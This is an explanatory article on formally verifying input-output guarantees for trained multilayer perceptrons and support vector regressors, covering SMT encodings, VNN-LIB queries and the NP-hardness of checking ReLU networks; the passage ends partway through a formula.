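# Proving input-output guarantees for trained multilayer perceptrons and support vector regressors

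## The two kinds of model, and why testing gives no guarantee

Regression means learning a real-valued function from examples, such as one that predicts the position of a robot's hand from its joint angles, or the fuel left in an aircraft's tank from a few sensor readings. The examples form a training set of input vectors $x_i$ paired with labels $y_i$ from some unknown process. A learning algorithm picks a function $f$ that comes close to these labels and, ideally, to the process's true outputs on new inputs. Two common families of such functions are the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of neural network, and the support vector regressor (SVR), which compares a new input with stored training examples.

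Once trained, a model of either kind is a formula with fixed numbers in it. One can therefore ask for a mathematical proof that every input in a stated range gives an output in a stated range, as well as for good average accuracy. Such proofs belong to formal methods, the use of logic and mathematics to establish that software behaves correctly. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) describe these methods as established in the development of conventional flight software but new to machine learning.

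### Multilayer perceptrons

An MLP consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. In the simplest case there are $n$ inputs, one output and a single "hidden" layer of $m$ neurons between them. Hidden neuron $j$ multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant $b_j$ (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation function. The output neuron forms a weighted sum of what the hidden neurons produce and adds a bias of its own:

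$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,\sigma(a_j\cdot x+b_j)+d$$

Here $a_j$ is the vector of weights into neuron $j$, $c_j$ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and $d$ is the output bias. Pulina and Tacchella use exactly this form in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. The output neuron has no activation function, as is usual in regression, so that it can take any real value.

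Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, list the common choices of $\sigma$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\max(0,z)$, which is zero for negative $z$ and $z$ otherwise. The first two involve exponentials, while the ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so verifying them calls for quite different proof techniques.

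A deeper MLP repeats the hidden step. Starting from $h_0=x$, hidden layer $k$ computes $h_k=\sigma(W_k h_{k-1}+b_k)$, where $W_k$ is the layer's weight matrix, $b_k$ is its bias vector, and $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a bias.

A network with one input and two logistic neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(x)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-1)$$

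In the general formula this means $a_1=a_2=1$, $b_1=0$, $b_2=-1$, $c_1=1$, $c_2=-1$ and $d=0$. The output is $0.500-0.269=0.231$ at $x=0$, 0.231 again at $x=1$, and 0.150 at $x=2$.

In a real network the weights come from training, usually by back-propagation. The algorithm runs the training inputs through the network, measures the total error, adjusts every weight and bias to reduce it, and repeats. Different training data lead to different weights, and the procedure doesn't limit the network's output far from the training examples.

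### Support vector regressors

Support vector regression starts from a tolerance. The engineer picks a number $\varepsilon$ and accepts any prediction within $\varepsilon$ of its label; beyond that, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. This is the ε-insensitive loss:

$$|y-f(x)|_\varepsilon=\max(0,\;|y-f(x)|-\varepsilon)$$

The statistician Vladimir Vapnik devised it so that a regressor would depend on only a few of its training examples, as support vector classifiers already did (Schölkopf, Smola et al., 2000).

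The derivation in Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, begins with a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i |y_i-f(x_i)|_\varepsilon$$

The first term favours a flat function and the second a close fit. The engineer also chooses the constant $C>0$, which sets the trade-off between them.

The standard way to solve this problem attaches two non-negative multipliers to each training example. One, $\alpha_i$, can be positive only if the label lies at least $\varepsilon$ above the prediction; the other, $\alpha_i^*$, only if it lies at least $\varepsilon$ below. Their difference $\beta_i=\alpha_i-\alpha_i^*$ is the coefficient that ends up in the model. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ must vanish, which gives $w=\sum_i\beta_i x_i$ and hence

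$$f(x)=\sum_i\beta_i\,(x_i\cdot x)+b$$

The derivative with respect to $b$ must also vanish, which gives $\sum_i\beta_i=0$. Increasing $b$ raises every prediction without changing the function's flatness, so at the best $b$ the examples above the function and those below it must balance. Each unit of excess error adds $C$ to the objective, so no multiplier can exceed $C$. Since at most one of an example's two multipliers is nonzero, every $\beta_i$ lies between $-C$ and $C$.

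Most of the coefficients may well be zero, because an example whose prediction error is strictly below $\varepsilon$ has $\beta_i=0$ and drops out of the sum. The examples with $\beta_i\neq 0$ are the support vectors. They lie on the edge of the tolerance band or outside it, and any outside it have a coefficient of exactly $C$ or $-C$.

So far the function is linear. To make it curve, one replaces the dot product $x_i\cdot x$ with a kernel $k(x_i,x)$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

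$$f(x)=\sum_i\beta_i\,k(x_i,x)+b$$

This works because the training problem uses the inputs only through their dot products. A suitable kernel equals a dot product between longer vectors of derived features, so there is no need to compute those vectors. For two-dimensional inputs, $(x\cdot x')^2$ equals the dot product of the vectors $(x_1^2,\sqrt2\,x_1x_2,x_2^2)$ built from each input. This can save a great deal of computation, because images of 28 by 28 pixels have about $3.7\times10^{16}$ features of degree seven, by Smola and Schölkopf's count.

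The linear kernel is the dot product $x\cdot x'$. The polynomial kernel is $(x\cdot x'+r)^q$, with $r\ge0$ and a whole-number degree $q$. The Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, with $\gamma>0$. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger $\gamma$.

A regressor with two support vectors, at 0 and 1, makes a companion to the small network. With coefficients 1 and −1, a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma=1$ and $b=0$, it is

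$$f(x)=e^{-x^2}-e^{-(x-1)^2}$$

The coefficients sum to zero, as they must. The output is 0.632 at $x=0$ and −0.632 at $x=1$.

### Fixed functions, preconditions and postconditions

Once trained, a feedforward network is "always deterministic", as Radoslaw Zakrzewski wrote in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*. The same input gives the same output every time, just as with a look-up table. Zakrzewski, who worked on fuel systems at the aerospace company Goodrich, thought neural networks had a reputation for unpredictability because people confused the trained network with the training process, which can be unpredictable. A verifier can therefore ignore how training went and study the finished formula. The same is true of a trained SVR, because its support vectors, coefficients and kernel no longer change. It isn't true of a model that keeps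 learning in service, because new weights make a new function that the old proof doesn't cover.

A guarantee about a fixed function has two parts. The precondition defines the inputs it covers, and the postcondition is the requirement the output must meet for all of them. For a model that recommends a drug dose, the precondition might confine the patient's weight and blood values to the ranges doctors intend the model for, and the postcondition might require a dose between the permitted minimum and maximum. For a robot arm, the precondition could limit each joint angle, and the postcondition could require the hand's predicted position to stay within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace along one axis. Neither postcondition requires the output to be accurate, so a dose can lie within the permitted range and still be wrong for the patient.

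### Test sets, random sampling and proof

People usually judge a regression model by measuring its error on examples not used in training. This estimates how the model performs on typical inputs from the same source, which is often all one needs, but it gives little information about the worst input. Pulina and Tacchella trained a robot-arm network with a typical held-out error of 0.024 metres, which they considered very satisfactory, and still found joint angles for which its prediction fell outside the permitted range.

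One could instead test inputs on a grid. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculates how many evaluations this takes when each input's range is divided into 20 steps. Five inputs need about 4 million evaluations, and ten need $1.67\times10^{13}$. At 20 million evaluations a second, ten inputs would take just under ten days and twenty would take over four hundred billion years. Even a completed grid would leave the inputs between its points untested.

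Random sampling avoids the explosion, because the number of tests needn't grow with the number of inputs. What it gives in return is a statement about probability. Suppose a random input breaks the postcondition with probability $p$. The chance that $N$ independent tests all miss the problem is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If a robot arm has six joints and a faulty region spans a tenth of each joint's range, that region fills only $0.1^6$, or one millionth, of the input space. Ten thousand uniformly random tests will all miss it with probability 0.99. A million tests will all miss it with probability 0.37.

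Reducing the chance of a miss to $\delta$ requires $N\ge\ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$ tests. For $p=10^{-6}$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, that is about 13.8 million, which is feasible. Zakrzewski gives $10^{-9}$ as a typical acceptable failure probability in civil aircraft, and for $p=10^{-9}$ with the same $\delta$, the number rises to 13.8 billion. However many tests pass, $p$ may still be positive. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely before testing, the expected value of $p$ after $N$ passed tests is $1/(N+2)$, which is never zero.

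I would add a further weakness, which Zakrzewski also discusses: $p$ depends on the distribution from which the tester draws.

Inputs in service may follow a different distribution from the test inputs, and the machine could operate every day in a region that uniform sampling almost never hits.

Unlike testing, a proof covers every input that meets the precondition, whatever the distribution. For the small network, a finite calculation is enough to cover infinitely many inputs. The slope of the logistic function lies between 0 and 1/4, so the slope of $\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-1)$ lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Every point between 0 and 2 is within 1/2 of one of the points 0, 1 and 2, where the outputs are 0.231, 0.231 and 0.150. Over a distance of 1/2, the output can change by at most 0.125. Hence, for every $x$ from 0 to 2, the output lies between 0.02 and 0.36. Without the bound on the slope, the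 three evaluations would establish the output only at those three points. The argument for the small regressor is shorter. Both kernel values lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1 for every real input.

These bounds are valid but loose, since the network's true maximum on that range is about 0.245. A finer grid would tighten them, but the computation required again grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Testing is still useful alongside proof, because a single failed test is enough to show that a postcondition is false.

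### Origins

The combination of grid and slope bound is Zakrzewski's method, from *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001). He wanted to get networks approved for civil aircraft as replacements for large look-up tables; Global Patent Index's *EP 1250648 B1* (2003) lists a priority filing from December 1999. Leofante and colleagues class this work as analytical and date automated verification of MLPs to Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper. For SVRs, Leofante and Tacchella (2016), in *Learning in physical domains*, proved that predictions stay bounded by using satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. But in the mid-1990s, before any of this work, Thrun had proved by computer that all inputs in a given box receive the same class, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed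 Representations*. His program assumed the opposite conclusion and used linear programming to show that no activations of the network could satisfy it. Thrun wanted readable rules, and his networks output classes rather than the numbers a regressor gives, but later verifiers also assume the opposite of what they want to prove and look for a contradiction.

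## Stating the guarantee as a formula and checking that it is valid

For a fixed model $f$, the precondition and the postcondition combine into one formula:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big((\mathrm{pre}(x)\wedge y=f(x))\rightarrow \mathrm{post}(y)\big)$$

The symbols $\forall x\,\forall y$ mean "for every input $x$ and every output value $y$", $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Inside the brackets, $\mathrm{pre}(x)$ is the precondition, $y=f(x)$ makes $y$ the model's output for $x$, and $\mathrm{post}(y)$ is the postcondition. In their 2018 survey, Leofante and colleagues call a guarantee of this form an invariance property, and most of the work they review deals with such properties.

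The arrow in $A\rightarrow B$ is weaker than "if" in ordinary speech. The formula is shorthand for $\neg A\vee B$, "$A$ is false or $B$ is true", so it is false only when $A$ is true and $B$ is false. An input outside the precondition can't make the formula false, whatever the model outputs. For example, a dosing guarantee for patients between 40 and 120 kilograms can hold for a model that recommends a lethal dose for a 30-kilogram patient.

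Since $f$ gives each input exactly one output, the shorter formula $\forall x\,(\mathrm{pre}(x)\rightarrow\mathrm{post}(f(x)))$ means the same thing. The longer formula is easier for a program to work with, because the program can replace $y=f(x)$ with small equations, one or more for each neuron or kernel term, and handle them separately.

### From validity to a search for a counterexample

A formula is valid if it is true for every assignment of values to its variables, and satisfiable if it is true for at least one. Proving the guarantee means showing that its formula is valid, but the available programs decide satisfiability. They can still check the guarantee by testing the formula's negation, because a formula is always true exactly when its negation is never true, and so unsatisfiable.

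To negate the guarantee, write $A$ for $\mathrm{pre}(x)\wedge y=f(x)$ and $B$ for $\mathrm{post}(y)$. Denying that something holds for all values amounts to claiming that it fails for some, so the negation is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\;\neg(A\rightarrow B)$$

where $\exists$ means "there is". Replacing the arrow by its definition gives $\neg(\neg A\vee B)$. An "or" is false only when both sides are false, which leaves $A\wedge\neg B$. The guarantee therefore holds exactly when no $x$ and $y$ satisfy

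$$\mathrm{pre}(x)\wedge y=f(x)\wedge\neg\,\mathrm{post}(y)$$

Any $x$ and $y$ that satisfy the negated formula form a counterexample, because $x$ meets the precondition and the model's output for it, $y$, breaks the postcondition. Every counterexample also satisfies the negated formula, so an exact search can't overlook one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes the procedure, in which a verifier compiles the network and the property into a formula, negates it and passes the result to a solver.

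Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the model on it once, but there is no such quick test for "unsatisfiable", which is a claim about infinitely many inputs. For this reason, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, requires the tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample when two tools disagree, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

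### How an SMT solver searches

An SMT solver divides the work of deciding satisfiability between a part that handles "and", "or" and "not" and a part that handles the arithmetic. Take this formula in one real variable:

$$(u\le 0\;\vee\;u\ge 3)\;\wedge\;u\ge 1\;\wedge\;u\le 2$$

The solver first replaces each constraint with a letter, which turns the formula into $(P\vee Q)\wedge R\wedge S$. A SAT solver, which handles formulas made only of true-or-false letters, then searches for truth values that satisfy it. Suppose it makes $P$, $R$ and $S$ true. The theory solver, which handles the arithmetic, finds that $u\le0$ ($P$) and $u\ge1$ ($R$) can't both hold, and it returns this conflict as a new condition, $\neg(P\wedge R)$. Since $R$ must be true, $P$ must now be false and $Q$ true. But $u\ge3$ ($Q$) contradicts $u\le2$ ($S$), which adds $\neg(Q\wedge S)$. No truth values satisfy the enlarged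 formula, so the original is unsatisfiable. If the theory solver had found a consistent set of constraints, it would have returned a value for $u$.

The SAT solver also avoids trying every combination of truth values. As Leofante and colleagues explain, the usual algorithm picks a value for one letter and works out every value that this choice forces. If some letter would have to be both true and false, the algorithm traces the forced values back to the choices responsible. It then records a condition that rules out that combination of choices, and undoes enough choices to satisfy the condition. One such condition can rule out many combinations of truth values.

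For ReLU networks the constraints are usually linear. Each one compares a sum of variables, each multiplied by a constant, with another constant. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that if the constants are fractions and a solution exists, then there is a solution in which every variable is a fraction. A solver can therefore print a counterexample without rounding.

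### A small ReLU network

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons shows what such a formula looks like in full. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The precondition is

$$0\le x_1\le1\;\wedge\;0\le x_2\le1$$

To write the model in linear arithmetic, give each neuron's weighted sum a variable of its own and express the ReLU as two conditional statements, as Albarghouthi does:

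$$\begin{aligned}
&z_1=x_1-x_2\;\wedge\;(z_1>0\rightarrow h_1=z_1)\;\wedge\;(z_1\le0\rightarrow h_1=0)\\
\wedge\;&z_2=x_1+x_2-1\;\wedge\;(z_2>0\rightarrow h_2=z_2)\;\wedge\;(z_2\le0\rightarrow h_2=0)\\
\wedge\;&y=h_1+h_2
\end{aligned}$$

We call this conjunction $N$. Each arrow contains an implicit "or", and the SAT solver branches on the alternatives. The length of $N$ grows linearly with the number of neurons and connections, so the formula is easy to write down even for a large network.

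Values satisfy $N$ exactly when they come from a real run of the network, so the check misses no counterexample and every counterexample it reports is genuine. For a logistic activation, linear constraints can only enclose the curve. The check then still misses no counterexample, but it may report some that no run of the network produces.

Consider the guarantee that $y\le1.25$ for all inputs in the square. Its negated formula is

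$$0\le x_1\le1\;\wedge\;0\le x_2\le1\;\wedge\;N\;\wedge\;y>1.25$$

This is unsatisfiable, so the guarantee is true, though it takes a case analysis of the two neurons or a bound on their outputs to prove it. For the guarantee $y\le0.9$, only the last part changes:

$$0\le x_1\le1\;\wedge\;0\le x_2\le1\;\wedge\;N\;\wedge\;y>0.9$$

Here a satisfying assignment exists, so the guarantee is false. At $x=(1,0)$ the weighted sums are $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $h_1=1$, $h_2=0$ and $y=1$, which exceeds 0.9.

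A support vector regressor fits the same scheme. For the regressor $e^{-x^2}-e^{-(x-1)^2}$, the middle part becomes $k_1=e^{-x^2}\wedge k_2=e^{-(x-1)^2}\wedge y=k_1-k_2$. This formula has no cases to distinguish, but it includes exponentials, which a solver for linear constraints can't handle directly.

### Output ranges, global and local

The simplest postcondition is a range for the output. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give an example from adaptive cruise control, where a ReLU network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons outputs a suggested acceleration for the car. Its inputs are the car's speed, between 0 and 50, its speed relative to the car in front, between −50 and 50, and the distance between them, between 0 and 150. The output must satisfy $-3\le y\le1$. The negation is $y<-3\vee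 y>1$, so the solver must rule out outputs that are too low and outputs that are too high. The sentence below the formula instead gives the permitted range as −1 to 3, and a verifier would check whichever version the user entered.

A postcondition can also depend on the input. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that predicts a pendulum's next state from its current one. The postcondition requires the predicted state to have no more energy than the current state, because a pendulum left alone doesn't gain energy. In the formula, $\mathrm{post}(y)$ becomes $\mathrm{post}(x,y)$, and the argument about negation stays the same.

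Researchers call a property global if it covers the whole input domain and local if it covers only part of it, most often the area around one chosen input. The distinction isn't sharp. Leofante and colleagues call Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm guarantee global, even though it restricts every input to an interval, because those intervals make up the domain the network is meant for.

### Robustness around a point

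Robustness is the usual local property. It requires that small changes to an input $x^*$ make little difference to the output. For a classifier the predicted class must stay the same. A regressor's output nearly always moves a little, so the user has to choose two tolerances, $\delta$ for the input and $\varepsilon$ for the output:

$$\forall x\;\big(\|x-x^*\|\le\delta\rightarrow|f(x)-f(x^*)|\le\varepsilon\big)$$

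Because $x^*$ is fixed, $f(x^*)$ is a constant, so this property is another bound on the output range over a small region. The small ReLU network outputs 0 at $x^*=(0.5,0.5)$. If each input may change by up to 0.1 and the output must change by no more than 0.1, the property is false, because the network outputs 0.2 at $(0.6,0.4)$.

Such a proof covers only inputs near $x^*$, so proving robustness around a thousand test inputs does not prove it for inputs outside those neighborhoods. The global version requires $|f(x)-f(x')|\le\varepsilon$ for every pair of covered inputs within $\delta$ of each other. This requirement is much stronger, and it involves two unknown inputs.

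### Monotonicity

Monotonicity also compares two runs of the model. One would expect a model that predicts house prices not to lower its estimate when the floor area rises and everything else stays the same. With floor area as the first input, the property is

$$\forall x\,\forall x'\;\big((\mathrm{pre}(x)\wedge\mathrm{pre}(x')\wedge x_1\ge x'_1\wedge x_2=x'_2\wedge\dots\wedge x_n=x'_n)\rightarrow f(x)\ge f(x')\big)$$

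The negated formula must contain the model twice, once with the variables $x$ and $y$ and once with fresh copies $x'$ and $y'$, followed by the condition $y<y'$. This makes it about twice as long as the formula for an output range. A counterexample is a pair of inputs.

The small ReLU network is monotone in $x_1$, because both weighted sums rise with $x_1$ and a ReLU never falls when its input rises. It isn't monotone in $x_2$, because with $x_1=0.5$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, and raising $x_2$ further to 1 brings the output back to 0.5.

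A small change turns the formula into a test of fairness. Xie and colleagues let the two inputs differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, and require the outputs to be equal.

### Equivalence of two models

An engineer who wants to replace a large network with a smaller, faster one may want proof that the two agree. Leofante and colleagues write equivalence of $f$ and $g$ as

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall w\;\big((\mathrm{pre}(x)\wedge y=f(x)\wedge\mathrm{post}(y)\wedge w=g(x)\wedge\mathrm{post}(w))\rightarrow y=w\big)$$

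and suggest replacing $y=w$ by $\|y-w\|<\varepsilon$ where exact equality is too strict, as it nearly always is for separately trained regressors. Nothing in the formula requires $f$ and $g$ to be models of the same kind, so one could be a perceptron and the other a support vector regressor.

The postconditions stand to the left of the arrow, so the formula is true for any input where either postcondition fails. Suppose $\mathrm{post}$ is $y\le1$ and, for some input, $f$ outputs 0.5 while $g$ outputs 100. Then $\mathrm{post}(w)$ is false, and this input does not count as a violation. To avoid this, one can drop both postconditions from the comparison or prove separately that both models always meet them.

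### Invertibility, and a misplaced implication

With invertibility the question runs from outputs back to inputs. Leofante and colleagues print it, in their notation for the network, as

$$\forall y.\,\exists x.\,(\mathrm{post}(y)\wedge y=\nu(x))\Longrightarrow\mathrm{pre}(x)$$

The implication has to lie within the scope of "there exists $x$", as otherwise the last $x$ would refer to nothing. Read this way, the formula is true of almost every network. For a given $y$, it needs only one $x$ that makes the implication true, and any $x$ with $\nu(x)\neq y$ does this by making the left side false. For example, suppose the precondition for the small ReLU network is the unit square and the postcondition is $y\ge100$. No input in the square gives an output of 100, but $x=(0,0)$, whose output is 0, still satisfies the formula for $y=100$. The printed formula can fail only if the network is constant,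 its output meets the postcondition, and no input meets the precondition.

The survey's own explanation makes the intended property fairly clear. It describes a "realization" as an input that meets the precondition and produces a given output pattern. That calls for an "and" under the existential quantifier:

$$\forall y\;\big(\mathrm{post}(y)\rightarrow\exists x\,(\mathrm{pre}(x)\wedge y=f(x))\big)$$

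In words, each output that meets the postcondition has a permitted input that produces it. Another possible repair would keep the implication and change "there exists $x$" to "for all $x$", which would require every input whose output meets the postcondition to meet the precondition. That is equivalent to an ordinary guarantee that no input outside the precondition produces such an output, so the survey would have had no reason to list it as a separate type.

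The corrected property is harder to check than the others. Its negation is "some $y$ meets the postcondition, but no permitted $x$ produces it", which still contains a statement about all $x$, so a solver for quantifier-free formulas can't check it directly. It is easier to look for a permitted input that produces one particular output $p$. The formula $\mathrm{pre}(x)\wedge f(x)=p$ has no quantifiers, and if it is unsatisfiable, no such input exists. Leofante and colleagues suggest using such results to debug a network before it is deployed.

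### Empty preconditions

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so any guarantee is valid if no input meets its precondition. Suppose an engineer swaps two bounds for the small ReLU network and writes $0.8\le x_1\le0.2$. No input satisfies these bounds, so a solver will confirm the guarantee that $y\le-5$, even though the network's output is never negative.

The mistake is harder to spot when each constraint looks sensible by itself. One line of a specification might restrict a temperature to between 15 and 35 degrees while another, written for rescaled data, restricts every input to between 0 and 1. A simple safeguard is to run the solver on $\mathrm{pre}(x)\wedge y=f(x)$, without the negated postcondition. If this formula has no solution, either the precondition is empty or the encoding of the model contradicts itself, and any guarantee proved from them holds trivially.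 The check won't detect a precondition that can be satisfied but is narrower than its author intended.

### The VNN-LIB format

Verifiers need a common way to receive a model and a property. Demarchi and colleagues describe version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, a format for this purpose. The network is stored in ONNX, a format for moving trained networks between programs, and the property is written in the style of SMT-LIB, the standard language of SMT solvers. The paper's list of network operations includes neither squaring nor a plain exponential, both of which a Gaussian kernel uses, so the format was not well suited to support vector regressors.

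In version 2.0, leaving out the opening line with the version number, the guarantee $y\le1.25$ for the small ReLU network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.25))
```

Indices start at 0, so `X[0]` is $x_1$, and each comparison sign comes before the two values it compares. All the assertions must hold at once. The first four are the precondition and the last is the negated postcondition, while the ONNX file supplies $y=f(x)$. Ladner and colleagues explain that VNN-COMP treats the whole text as the definition of a counterexample, so "unsat" means the verifier has proved the guarantee and "sat" means it has found a violation.

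This convention is easy to get backwards, especially because Demarchi and colleagues present their cruise-control property in positive form, with the postcondition describing the safe outputs. If a user wrote `(<= Y[0] 1.25)` in the last line, the solver would search for an input that satisfies the postcondition. It would find one at once, such as $(0,0)$, and the user would mistake it for a violation. More dangerously, if every covered input broke the postcondition, the same error would produce "unsat", which the user would mistake for a proof.

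VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar, and developers wrote parsers that accepted slightly different languages. It also could not specify whether the numbers in a query were real or floating-point. It assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file to state monotonicity. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the solver then could not detect that the two copies were identical, and that the file it checked was not the deployed one.

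The new version lets a query declare several networks and mark one as a copy of another. Leaving out the bounds on the inputs, a search for a violation of monotonicity in $x_2$ becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] V[0]))
(assert (>= X[1] V[1]))
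(assert (< Y[0] W[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line lets a solver apply what it has deduced about one copy to the other. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, marks two networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Queries can also constrain the values of hidden layers.

In version 2.0, each input and output has a numeric type. A user who chooses the type `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the result may be wrong for the deployed program, which computes with rounded ones. This version also defines exactly what a query means. Given the networks, a query is satisfiable if some assignment of inputs makes all its assertions true. Roy and colleagues formalised the definition in Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, so that developers could prove their own tools correct against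 it. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so someone must supply the meaning of the network file separately for each version of ONNX.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the standard's release in December 2025, along with ready-made parsers. By July 2026 every benchmark in VNN-COMP's regular track had a version in the new format. The competing tools could read most of these and fell back on version 1.0 when a benchmark used a construct they didn't support.

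## How hard the check is for each kind of model

A check can be hard because it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every model and property, or because an algorithm exists but takes impractically long on some inputs. Checking a ReLU network with linear conditions is decidable, though the worst cases probably take exponential time. Nobody knows whether the check is decidable for deep networks of logistic or tanh neurons. For support vector regressors, the difficulty depends on the kernel.

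### ReLU networks: finitely many linear cases

A ReLU neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. If we fix the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and the states become linear inequalities on its input. For example, the network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs $2x_1-1$ wherever both neurons are active. We can then search for a counterexample with those states by solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Known algorithms do this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the length of the linear program's description.

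A network with $m$ ReLU neurons has at most $2^m$ combinations of neuron states. The question is decidable because we can solve one linear program for each combination, but this is impractical. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Ladner and colleagues list among the competition's benchmarks have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations.

Whether a faster method could exist for all networks is a question about NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. The problem "does this guarantee have a counterexample?" is in NP because the list of neuron states can serve as the certificate, and one linear program then confirms that a counterexample exists. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives this argument and uses it to show that the check takes polynomial time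 if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

### Encoding a logical formula in a network

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. To show that the check for ReLU networks is NP-complete, it is enough to translate 3-SAT into it in polynomial time, because 3-SAT is NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes the formula true.

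Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a translation that VNN-COMP also uses, in its SAT ReLU benchmark. A formula with $v$ letters and $c$ clauses becomes a network with $v$ inputs, one hidden layer of $c+2v$ ReLU neurons, and two outputs. Take

$$(p\vee q)\wedge(\neg p\vee q)\wedge(p\vee\neg q)$$

which is true only when $p$ and $q$ are both true. (Clauses of two letters keep the arithmetic short, but formulas made only of such clauses are easy to solve. The hardness needs three.) The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for $p$ and $q$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

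$$n_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2),\quad n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad n_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

The first output is $y_1=1-n_1-n_2-n_3$, which equals 1 when every clause is true.

This works for inputs of 0 and 1, but the precondition can only confine each input to the interval from 0 to 1, and fractions cause trouble. Add a fourth clause, $\neg p\vee\neg q$, with the neuron $n_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, and subtract $n_4$ from $y_1$ as well. No truth values satisfy all four clauses, yet at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ all four neurons output 0 and $y_1=1$. The second output exists to reject such inputs:

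$$y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2-1)$$

Each input $x_i$ adds $x_i$ to $y_2$ if it is at most $\tfrac12$ and $1-x_i$ if it is larger, so $y_2$ is zero only if each input is 0 or 1. At $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $y_2$ equals 1.

The query is whether some input in the square gives $y_1\ge1$ and $y_2\le0$. With three clauses the only such input is $(1,1)$, and with four there is none. The corresponding guarantee is the postcondition $y_1<1\vee y_2>0$, which holds on the whole square exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on 3-SAT, and hence on every problem in NP. The competition uses the construction to catch faulty verifiers, because whoever generates the formulas knows the right answers in advance.

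One output is already enough for hardness, so a regressor gains nothing from its simpler form. Sälzer and Lange replace the pair of outputs by a single sum, which for the three-clause formula is

$$y=|x_1-\tfrac12|+|x_2-\tfrac12|-n_1-n_2-n_3$$

Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. The sum of the absolute values grows as the inputs approach 0 or 1 and is at most 1, while any false clause lowers the output. So $y$ reaches 1 only at a satisfying assignment, here $(1,1)$. With the fourth clause, the output never rises above 0. Checking an upper bound on the output of a network with one hidden layer is therefore as hard as 3-SAT.

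### The 2017 proof and its repair

Guy Katz and colleagues published a reduction of this kind in 2017. Sälzer and Lange accept the theorem but found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it. This requires a limit on the number of digits in the input, which they did not give. Guessing neuron states avoids the difficulty and also supplies the missing limit, because any solvable linear program with fractions as coefficients has a solution with a modest number of digits.

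The other gap concerned fractional inputs. For a small $\varepsilon$, Katz and colleagues required

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\varepsilon)\le\varepsilon$$

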